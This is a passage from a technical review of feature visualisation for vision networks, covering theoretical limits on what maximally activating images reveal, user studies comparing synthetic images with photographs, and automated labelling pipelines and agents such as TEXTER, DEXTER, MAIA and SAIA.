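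A more direct test would switch off the earlier units that contribute most to the response to the visualisation, then show the network photographs again. In the example at the start of this section, switching off the grid unit would leave the response to the dog photograph at 5, so the optimised image must activate the output through different units from the photograph. If an image of ears activated the output and switching off the ear unit lowered the response to the photograph from 5 to 2, that image would have isolated a real cause of the response, whatever the image's score.

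Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. Top dataset examples pass because they are photographs, yet they can still mislead, as the photograph of the lizard on gravel shows. The check may not be necessary either, since Fel and colleagues and *Feature Accentuation* both accept that an informative visualisation may have to depart from what is natural.

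### What a maximum reveals about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations display arbitrary content while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. They then asked when visualisations of networks in general are guaranteed to be informative.

Their theory treats a unit as a function f that turns an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, into an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both activation values. This assumption favours feature visualisation, because real optimisation may stop at a local optimum.

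The user then has to predict the activation for a new image. The theory covers three versions of this task: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it within a chosen error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The user may apply any rule to the information and may also know what kind of function the unit computes.

Two hypothetical units illustrate the difficulty. Each has a single input, x, which is the contrast of the stripes in an image and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose that no photograph has a contrast above 0.6. The first unit outputs x. The second computes 2.5x − 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero, as units in many networks do.

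| Stripe contrast | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a maximum of 1 at full contrast, so their visualisations show the same bold stripes. Both also have a minimum of 0 at zero contrast. On photographs, the first unit responds to stripes and the second never responds. At a contrast of 0.6, the first is closer to its maximum and the second is at its minimum, so even the easiest task is impossible without more information.

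The proof uses a similar pair of functions that differ more. Halfway between the inputs that give the minimum and the maximum, one function is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum. Any prediction for that point must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. The user could do equally well by ignoring the image and always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation.

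Extra knowledge about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A neural network computes it | No |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No |
| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No |
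| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

For exact and approximate predictions, only the last two kinds of function give a guarantee.

The result for weighted sums differs from the first-layer case, in which the best image has the same pattern as the filter, because the program limits the image differently. Suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, with values from 0 to 1. One unit computes 0.9p + 0.1(1 − q), and another computes 0.1p + 0.9(1 − q). Both reach their maximum when p is 1 and q is 0, and their minimum when the values are reversed. But for an all-white image, with both pixels at 1, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

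Limiting the image's overall magnitude, as in the first-layer case, would distinguish the two units by showing the relative sizes of their weights. Regularisation could restore reliable predictions for weighted sums in this way, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but it does not do so for networks in general.

### Guarantees and average usefulness

These results show that visualisations cannot guarantee correct predictions, because for almost any function that a user predicts correctly, there is another function with the same visualisation for which the same prediction is wrong. The images could still be a useful guide on average if training produces units like the first stripe detector far more often than units like the second.

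Geirhos and colleagues do not establish how often trained networks contain misleading units. Their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but estimating how often networks do learn them would require a much better understanding of which functions training on real data tends to produce.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people interpreted the visualisations. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during optimisation. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier to interpret (the rank correlation between turning and ease of interpretation was −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight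 line, had almost no correlation with ease of interpretation (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues treat the positive result as preliminary.

The same limits apply to top dataset examples, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently near them. But more measurements can distinguish functions that share a maximum. A single image with a contrast of 0.6 would distinguish the two stripe detectors, because one unit would respond at 0.6 and the other would not respond.

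## Do visualisations help people predict what a unit does?

A visualisation could improve people's guesses about a unit even though it cannot guarantee correct predictions. Researchers test this by showing a participant reference images for a unit, such as nine feature visualisations, and two new photographs, one of which activates the unit much more than the other. The participant chooses the photograph that they think activates the unit more. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

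A clear visualisation can be wrong, so asking people to rate its clarity, though easier, does not test whether they can predict what the unit does. Suppose a method produces a sharp, realistic lizard for the transformer unit that detects gravel. Viewers would probably rate the image highly. But if they were asked whether a lizard on a leaf or an empty gravel road activates the unit more, they would pick the lizard and be wrong. The unit's activations determine the correct answer, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the visualisation.

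### Synthetic images compared with photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* mainly tested how well people can predict the activations of 45 channels of GoogLeNet. Borowski and colleagues showed participants the images that activate a channel most and least, which were either photographs or visualisations made with the 2017 method. Participants then chose which of two other photographs would activate the channel more. These two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations, to make the task as easy as possible.

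The table gives the accuracy in two experiments, plus or minus two standard errors.

| Reference images | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest photographs | 92 ± 2% | 91 ± 3% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest visualisations | 82 ± 4% | 72 ± 4% |
| One strongest photograph | – | 73 ± 4% |
| One strongest visualisation | – | 64 ± 5% |

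Accuracy was close to chance without reference images, so the visualisations helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and said they were very confident far more often.

Experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was also similar for randomly chosen channels and for channels picked because their visualisations seemed easy to interpret, so a poor choice of examples does not explain the result. Opinions of the visualisations varied widely, and a few participants found them exhausting to understand.

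Photographs have an advantage here because the participants are also choosing between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. This justifies testing on photographs, but participants can still be right for the wrong reason. If the top photographs for the gravel unit all showed lizards on gravel, someone who thought it detected lizards would often choose correctly.

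### Hiding part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which such coincidences help less. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90-pixel-wide square covering part of the picture. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

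For the gravel unit, the correct copy would leave the most important gravel visible. Someone who thought the unit detected lizards would tend to choose the copy that leaves the lizard visible and would often be wrong.

The experiment covered 18 GoogLeNet channels, from nine layers and two branches within each layer. Each of the five conditions had fifty crowd workers who passed quality checks, and each person saw only one kind of reference image.

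| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine visualisations made with the 2017 method | 67% |
| Nine top dataset examples | 66–67% |
| Five top dataset examples and four visualisations | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Crowd workers did significantly worse without reference images than in any other condition, but the other conditions, including visualisations and photographs, did not differ significantly from one another. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

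People scored 60% without references because common sense helps. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would give about 63%, and so would choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. If the visualisations revealed the answer in about one trial in six, and people scored 60% in the rest, that would be enough to reach 67%.

Visualisations only matched photographs in this task, although they should have done better if optimisation separates causes from correlations, as *Feature Visualization* argues. Some of the photographs' advantage in the earlier task may have come from coincidences such as lizards on gravel, which help less when both choices are copies of one photograph. But the new task was also harder, which left less room for a difference to appear. Crowd workers do not explain the change, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the earlier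 experiment online and photographs again did better.

Accuracy varied more between units than between kinds of reference image. For most units it was close to chance or slightly above, while a few were much easier. One easy unit seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black visible in both the reference images and the test photographs. For one unit in an early layer, accuracy was clearly below chance, so participants may have relied on a misleading cue. Participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

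Using a square to cover part of the image also limits how precisely the task can test what activates a unit. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for GoogLeNet, the square covers 16% of the picture. A square over a dog's eyes would hide the surrounding fur too, so this task could not show whether the dog-fur unit needs eyes.

### Newer and larger networks

GoogLeNet is an old network, and its units might be unusually hard to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units in nine networks, using a version of the task with two different photographs. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. The main analysis used 76,000 responses.

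None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time in every network. Visualisations helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tested both. The researchers did not test visualisations of the two vision transformers because they found no method they considered sound. They thought the method by Ghiasi and colleagues amounted to a random search because it adds strong noise during optimisation, and reducing the noise made the images unintelligible.

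The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and with similarly less extreme ones at the weak end. Accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. The earlier scores of 72% and 82% therefore probably overstate how well visualisations help people predict a unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

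People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy when they used visualisations. Confident answers were more often correct in two networks at most, compared with almost every network when people used photographs as references. Someone who feels sure that they understand a visualisation may be no more likely to predict the unit's response correctly than someone who feels unsure.

### User studies of MACO and VITAL

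The experiments so far used variants of the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues used another task with hidden squares to compare that method with MACO, which fixes the strength of every frequency in the image. They analysed answers from 174 people in four groups. One group saw visualisations made with the 2017 method, one saw MACO images with the transparency map, one saw MACO images without it, and one saw no visualisations. The units were 19 class outputs in each of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

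In a pilot with 42 people, one of the two squares was again in the position that kept the activation highest, often on the background. People without visualisations chose correctly 83% of the time, so for the main experiment the researchers moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

They reported the results as differences in the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of being correct. The last column shows what these differences would mean if people without visualisations were correct 60% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

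| Group | Log-odds compared with no visualisations | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | +0.26 (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with transparency map | +0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency map | +0.92 | 79% |

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group that saw images from the 2017 method. The vision transformer was the hardest network to interpret.

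This is good evidence that MACO images convey something useful about class outputs, but that something may be little more than the class name. Someone who recognises a computer mouse in the visualisations knows to keep the mouse visible, and the words "computer mouse" might have helped just as much. Showing another group only the class names would have tested this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests a parallel study with meaningful learned directions, which often have no name in advance.

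The researchers also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Some may have misunderstood the instructions, but if visualisations had misled others, excluding them would hide that harm.

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL. In the first, 58 people rated how well visualisations matched a class name or a set of photographs, and described other visualisations in their own words. They rated VITAL's images much higher than those of the other methods, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the correct class names. This shows that people could recognise what the images depicted. But VITAL imitates the photographic patches that activate a hidden unit most, so we would expect its visualisations to resemble those patches even if they did not show what causes the unit to respond.

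The second study, with 42 people, tested predictions for four class outputs and nine hidden units in ResNet-50.

| Method | Correct for class outputs | Correct for hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| 2017 Fourier method | 90.48% | 87.30% |

VITAL scored highest for hidden units, where participants could not rely on a class name, but the published comparison included no group that worked without visualisations. In the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people scored 83% without any, so 87% may not be much of an improvement. The differences between methods are also small. The percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would mean VITAL beat MACO by only three answers.

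### How much harm do the artefacts do?

These results are for visualisation methods as researchers use them, with regularisation or some other treatment to make the images clearer. Poor scores therefore do not show how much harm the remaining stripes or noise did. People may also struggle because a unit responds to several unrelated things, or because knowing what activates it most strongly is little help in predicting its weaker responses.

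None of these experiments varied the strength of an artefact while keeping the network, the unit and the rest of the image the same. Comparing MACO with the 2017 method comes close, but the two methods produce different images rather than cleaner and noisier versions of the same one.

The 2023 experiment included an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose visualisations should contain fewer adversarial patterns. People using visualisations predicted what its units do significantly better than they did for the standard ResNet-50, as we would expect if adversarial patterns confuse people. But adversarial training also changes what the units detect, so the units may have been easier to understand. Even for this network, photographs helped people far more than visualisations did.

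The two MACO groups are a more controlled comparison, because the transparency map only fades parts of a finished image. The map did not significantly improve predictions, and the group without it scored slightly higher. This suggests that unimportant areas were not the main obstacle in those images, but it provides little evidence about the effect of noise or stripes in areas that remain visible.

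A direct test could start with one visualisation per unit and add stripes or noise at several strengths, without changing the unit's activation much. Each version would be shown to a different group of people, and all groups would choose between the same photographs. If accuracy fell as the pattern became stronger, the pattern would be the cause.

### Do researchers select images because they look plausible?

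Researchers often adjust a method until its images make sense to them. *Exemplary Natural Images* describes feature visualisation as partly art and engineering, and asks whether the attractive results show what a network really responds to. Judging by eye, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the best settings varied between networks and even between units in the same layer. They then replaced this judgement with an automatic procedure for their experiment.

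The objection is that such tuning weakens the evidence an image provides. Suppose half of all units detect something that people can recognise. An untuned method gives an intelligible image for 80% of these units and for 20% of the others. An intelligible image then raises the probability that the unit detects something recognisable from 50% to 80%. If tuning increases the two rates to 95% and 90%, more of the images are intelligible, but an intelligible image raises the probability only to 51%.

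Prediction tests can detect this problem, because an image that is merely plausible should not help people predict activations. Visualisations raised accuracy well above chance in the easiest task, which suggests that they are not pure invention. But the results also show that judging visualisations by their appearance is a poor substitute for testing them. The 2017 method produced well-known and attractive images of GoogLeNet, yet these did little to help people predict the effect of hiding part of a photograph.

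A prediction test detects a misleading image only if the answer the image suggests differs from the correct one. If every test photograph that activates the gravel unit contains a lizard, a false image of a lizard will still lead people to the right answer. Researchers can create cases where the answers differ by separating features that usually occur together, or by planting a known fault in a network, as a benchmark in the next section does.

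An accurate image can also score badly on this test. Suppose a unit responds to a faint pattern that people cannot see in photographs, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. A correct visualisation might show the pattern at high contrast, but people still could not tell which photograph contained it. Their accuracy would stay at 50%, even though a program that measured the pattern could predict the unit's response.

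## Do the artefacts mislead automated interpreters?

Vision networks have thousands of units, far more than people can study one at a time, so researchers increasingly use other models to label them. A typical automated pipeline has four steps:

1. Choose a unit.
2. Collect the photographs that activate it most, or synthesise images that activate it strongly.
3. Have a second model, usually one trained on both images and text, describe what the images have in common.
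4. Test the description on new images, for example by generating images that match it and measuring the unit's activation.

Errors can enter at each of the last three steps. The synthesised image may contain stripes that come from the optimiser. Even if the unit does respond to stripes, the describing model may name an object that usually has them. The test may then give this wrong label a high score, because the test images have stripes too.

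### Testing the label "zebra"

Suppose the visualisation of a hidden unit shows black and white stripes, and the describing model labels it "zebra". The unit may detect zebras or stripes in general. If the stripes are an artefact, it may detect something else, such as grass. The table gives invented activations for each possibility.

| Test image | Zebra detector | Stripe detector | Grass detector |
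|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Zebra on a plain background | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Striped fabric | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Zebra outline without stripes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple test of a label compares a unit's responses to images that match the label with its responses to unrelated images. If the program generates zebras on grass and compares them with red buses, the label "zebra" passes for a zebra detector, a stripe detector and a grass detector. Showing the zebras on a plain background rules out the label for the grass detector, but not for the stripe detector. Distinguishing the stripe detector from the zebra detector requires images of striped fabric and zebra outlines.

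The fabric is the better of these two tests. A line drawing is unlike the training photographs, so even a real zebra detector might barely respond to it.

### Faults planted in a network

Nobody knows the correct label for an ordinary hidden unit in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting 12 known faults in a ResNet-50. They altered a small share of the ImageNet training images and trained the network further, until certain triggers made it choose a particular wrong class. There were four faults of each type:

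- **Patch:** a small picture pasted into the photograph. For example, a smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog". These faults worked on 92% to 98% of test images.
- **Style:** a texture that style transfer applies to the whole photograph. Elephant skin, for example, leads to "ice cream". These worked on 82% to 100%.
- **Natural feature:** an object that happens to be in the photograph. A fork, for example, leads to "cicada". These worked on only 31% to 43%.

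Half of the patch and style faults worked only on photographs of one class. Wood grain, for instance, made the network classify photographs of ladles as capuchin monkeys.

The researchers then used nine methods to synthesise images that might reveal the triggers:

- TABOR, a method from security research, reconstructs a trigger by optimisation.
- Four kinds of feature visualisation maximise either the output for the wrong class or hidden units that contribute to it. They represent the image as Fourier waves or draw it with a CPPN, a pattern-producing network like the one used to fool AlexNet.
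- The adversarial patch method optimises a patch that causes the wrong answer when pasted into photographs.
- Two generator methods do the same with an image generator, by adjusting its internal activations or by training it further.
- SNAFUE looks for pieces of real images that the network represents much like the generator's patches.

For each method, 100 people saw ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw images from all nine methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four faults of each type. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

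| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, hidden units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, hidden units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, further training | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
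| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People did no better than guessing with the Fourier visualisations, which are the closest to the 2017 recipe. They did much better with the CPPN images for the same class outputs, so the way a program represents the image can determine whether people find the fault.

Some images misled people. With the CPPN images for class outputs, 97 of 100 people identified the smiley, but nobody identified elephant skin or wood grain. Random guessing would have produced about 12 correct answers for each of those two, so the images must have made a wrong option look more likely.

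The style faults are the most relevant to texture. The network uses the texture in these cases, so the danger is that an interpreter will miss it. No method revealed these faults reliably, probably in part because several methods draw only a patch, whereas a style covers the whole photograph. TABOR, which the researchers had adapted to change the whole image for these faults, had the highest average for style.

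Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because the network learns an unusually strong link between the trigger and its output. The study used only 12 faults and multiple-choice questions, so the results may also depend on the survey's design.

### What agreement between people and CLIP would show

CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, judged the same visualisations by matching them to the same eight options. Its average confidence in the correct option ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods, while people chose the correct option 12% to 47% of the time. These are different measures, but Casper and colleagues concluded that people were the better and more consistent judges.

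The gap between people and CLIP was largest for some simple objects. Depending on the method, up to 98% of people identified the fork, but CLIP's confidence in it never exceeded 5%. For the sandwich, CLIP's confidence reached 95% with one method and only 15% with others.

If people and CLIP both choose the fork, the images must convey something about the planted fault, because we know that the fork is the trigger. We do not know what activates an ordinary unit, so agreement would show only that the image looks similar to both judges. CLIP learned from captions written by people, so it may share their tendency to see black and white stripes as a zebra. Both judges could also overlook a faint pattern that causes most of the response. Casper and colleagues point out that even a recognisable synthesised image may influence a network through hidden patterns, and that only further tests can rule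 this out.

Disagreement is not proof of an artefact either. CLIP failed to recognise forks that nearly everyone else could see.

Newer models also rate the clarity of images differently from people. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, four people and two models rated images of the same 100 DINOv3 features on a scale from 1 to 4, without seeing the names of the methods.

| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
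|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Gemini rated MACO's images much higher than DiffExplainer's, while people found the two about equally unclear. A researcher who used Gemini to choose between the two methods would have found a difference that people did not see.

### Turning a MACO image into text

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use feature visualisation as one stage of an automated explanation. Their method, TEXTER, describes why a classifier assigned a photograph to a particular class:

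1. Find the six units that contributed most to the answer. TEXTER estimates each contribution from the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values.
2. Use MACO, which fixes the strength of every frequency, to synthesise an image that maximises the sum of these six activations.
3. Run this image through the classifier, and convert the resulting features into CLIP's features with a linear map learned from ImageNet photographs.
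4. Compare the converted features with about 130 short phrases and keep the three most similar. A language model supplies 100 phrases typical of the class, and a vision-language model supplies 30 based on the photograph.

For one photograph of a cat, Text-To-Concept, an earlier method that uses the features of the whole photograph, produced "cushions", while TEXTER produced "whisker spots".

Yamauchi and colleagues noticed that MACO tends to repeat patterns, so they crop six patches from each image and average the similarity scores. This makes the number of copies matter less, but any stripes in the image still appear in the patches.

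The last step could also hide artefacts. Every available phrase suits the predicted class or the photograph, so even meaningless noise in a "cat" image would receive a phrase about cats. The researchers suggest that uniformly low similarity scores can indicate that the list lacks the right phrase, and such scores might also help to detect noise.

The first test checked whether the classifier assigned the MACO image to the same class as the original photograph. A ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, but this rose to 99% when TEXTER used sparse autoencoder features instead of the network's own units. An adversarial pattern could also pass this test, which only requires the classes to match. Even with the sparse autoencoder, the transformer's scores across all classes were only moderately similar for the two images (cosine similarity 0.44).

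The second test measured how well the phrases matched the MACO images. TEXTER scored higher than Text-To-Concept for every network, which is unsurprising because it selects phrases to match those images. When the phrases were compared with the original photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored higher for every network.

The third test is more informative because it measures how the classifier responds to parts of real photographs. A segmentation model marked the region each phrase describes. The program gradually added this region to a blank image, or deleted it from the photograph, and recorded the class score. A good phrase should give a high score for insertion and a low one for deletion.

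| Network | Phrases | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Random | 0.508 | 0.338 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.498 | 0.338 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.549 | 0.288 |
| ViT | Random | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| ViT | Text-To-Concept | 0.390 | 0.292 |
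| ViT | TEXTER | 0.405 | 0.270 |

TEXTER did best, though for the standard ResNet-50 it was only slightly better than phrases chosen at random from the list. The MACO images therefore seem to add some information about the decision. However, Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", because both phrases describe much the same region. The same problem would arise with "zebra" and "stripes".

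### Searching for words instead of pixels

Another way to keep noise out of an image is to optimise a text prompt. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) use a language model, BERT, to fill the gaps in a short sentence. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the program measures how strongly the image activates a class output. The gradient passes back through both models and changes the input that steers BERT's word choice. To describe a possible bias, a vision-language model then captions each of 50 images, and a second copy of that model turns the captions into a report.

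The researchers compared these optimised prompts with prompts containing only the class name. They made 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how many activated the intended class. For classes that the network recognises by relevant features, the average was almost the same with optimised prompts (87.9) as with the class name (86.4). For classes that it recognises by incidental features, the averages were 63.0 and 43.1. Optimising the words therefore helps most when the class name does not describe the features the network uses. One such class is "dog sled", for which none of the network's five most important features included a sled.

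Zhou and colleagues object that prompts can work for class outputs but fail for internal features, because text discards visual detail. Many internal features are hard to put into words, and a prompt can only lead to images that the diffusion model associates with it. Suppose a unit responds to diagonal stripes exactly four pixels wide. The prompt "diagonal stripes" would produce stripes of many widths, and no ordinary phrase would reliably produce the right one.

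A user study in *DEXTER* fits this objection. A hundred people compared synthesised images with the regions of photographs that the classifier relied on. They favoured DEXTER for similarities of meaning and context, but DiffExplainer for similarities of shape, texture and colour. DiffExplainer adjusts the prompt's numerical representation without restricting it to real words.

DEXTER can lose texture information again when it generates its report, because the final model works from captions. If the captions mention a zebra but not the width of its stripes, the report cannot include that width. Such a pipeline is unlikely to mistake pixel noise for a feature, but it may describe a texture detector as an object detector.

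### Agents that run their own experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, let a vision-language model investigate a unit for itself. Their agent, MAIA, writes short programs that can do the following:

- find the 15 ImageNet validation photographs that activate the unit most
- generate new images from text
- edit existing images, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse
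- measure the unit's activation and mark the regions that cause it

MAIA often begins with photographs, so noise from feature visualisation need not affect its first guess. It could initially label a neuron as a zebra detector, test it on generated images of striped fabric, and revise the label within one investigation.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three networks. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, an earlier system that only describes the top photographs. For a quarter of the units, they also compared its labels with those of human experts who had the same tools as MAIA.

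To score the three labels for each unit, the researchers had GPT-4 use each label to write prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven that should not, giving 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 chose the seven prompts that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers then generated images from the chosen prompts and measured the activations. MAIA's labels predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and were often as good as the experts' labels.

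This score measures whether a label predicts activations, but the label "zebra" could still score well for a stripe detector. The seven best prompts would describe zebras, and the seven worst might describe, say, buses and flowers. The label "stripes" would score about as well. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the method is informative only if the labels lead to relevant test images. They also found that MAIA needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples.

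*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent, SAIA, that makes the comparison stricter. SAIA looks for attributes that a model relies on to recognise a given object. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates two sets of images of the object, one with the suspected attribute and one without. If the model's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA starts a new round of experiments.

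In one case, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. But the test images with the highest scores showed children interacting with the bears, so SAIA formed a new hypothesis. SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds.

For a "zebra" output, SAIA could compare zebras with and without stripes. This would show whether the output depends on stripes, but not whether stripes are enough on their own, because every test image contains a zebra. The test also works only if the image generator can draw a zebra without stripes. If it adds them anyway, both sets will score highly, and a correct conclusion that the output depends on stripes will look wrong.

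Li and colleagues evaluated SAIA on 130 artificial models built to rely on particular attributes, such as colour, material or background, with 18 types of reliance in all. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when the chosen attribute was missing. SAIA's conclusions improved with further rounds of testing. The correct answer is known for each of these models, but they depend on an attribute in a much simpler way than a trained unit does.

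Researchers still use MAIA. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a MAIA agent that labels sparse autoencoder concepts using real, generated and edited images. A compact version of the agent's instructions recommends experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time, so the agent may still generalise from too few images. That version does not list feature visualisation among the agent's tools.

### Do synthetic and natural images lead to the same label?

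Carnemolla and colleagues made the most direct comparison in these studies. They trained classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, some on data with a gender imbalance. They wrote bias reports from DEXTER's synthetic images and from the training photographs, using the same captioning procedure for both. The two kinds of report had an average similarity of 0.90, measured by a model that compares the meaning of texts.

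This suggests that realistic synthetic images can lead to much the same description as photographs. But all the reports were about the ages of faces, so they would have been somewhat similar anyway. Comparing reports on different classifiers would show how similar. The result also concerns class outputs, and the synthetic images came from a diffusion model, so they are less likely to contain the noise and repeated stripes of ordinary feature visualisations.

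TEXTER and Text-To-Concept offer another comparison. To explain the same answer, TEXTER uses a MACO image and Text-To-Concept uses the original photograph. Their explanations can be very different, for example "whisker spots" and "cushions". However, they describe the features behind one classification, not the general behaviour of a single unit.

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) use natural and synthetic images that strongly activate units to measure how similar the units are, not to label them. In one of their examples, the "Siberian husky" output of a ResNet-18 responded most strongly to a photograph from the "dogsled" class, and also responded strongly to some snowy scenes. A describing model given only such photographs might label the output "sled" or "snow" instead of "husky".

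A direct experiment would have the same model label the same hidden units twice, once from feature visualisations and once from top dataset examples. It would then test both labels on the same new photographs, including some that fit only one of the two labels. For example, if a unit was labelled "stripes" from the visualisation and "zebra" from the dataset examples, photographs of striped fabric would be a fair test of which label was better.
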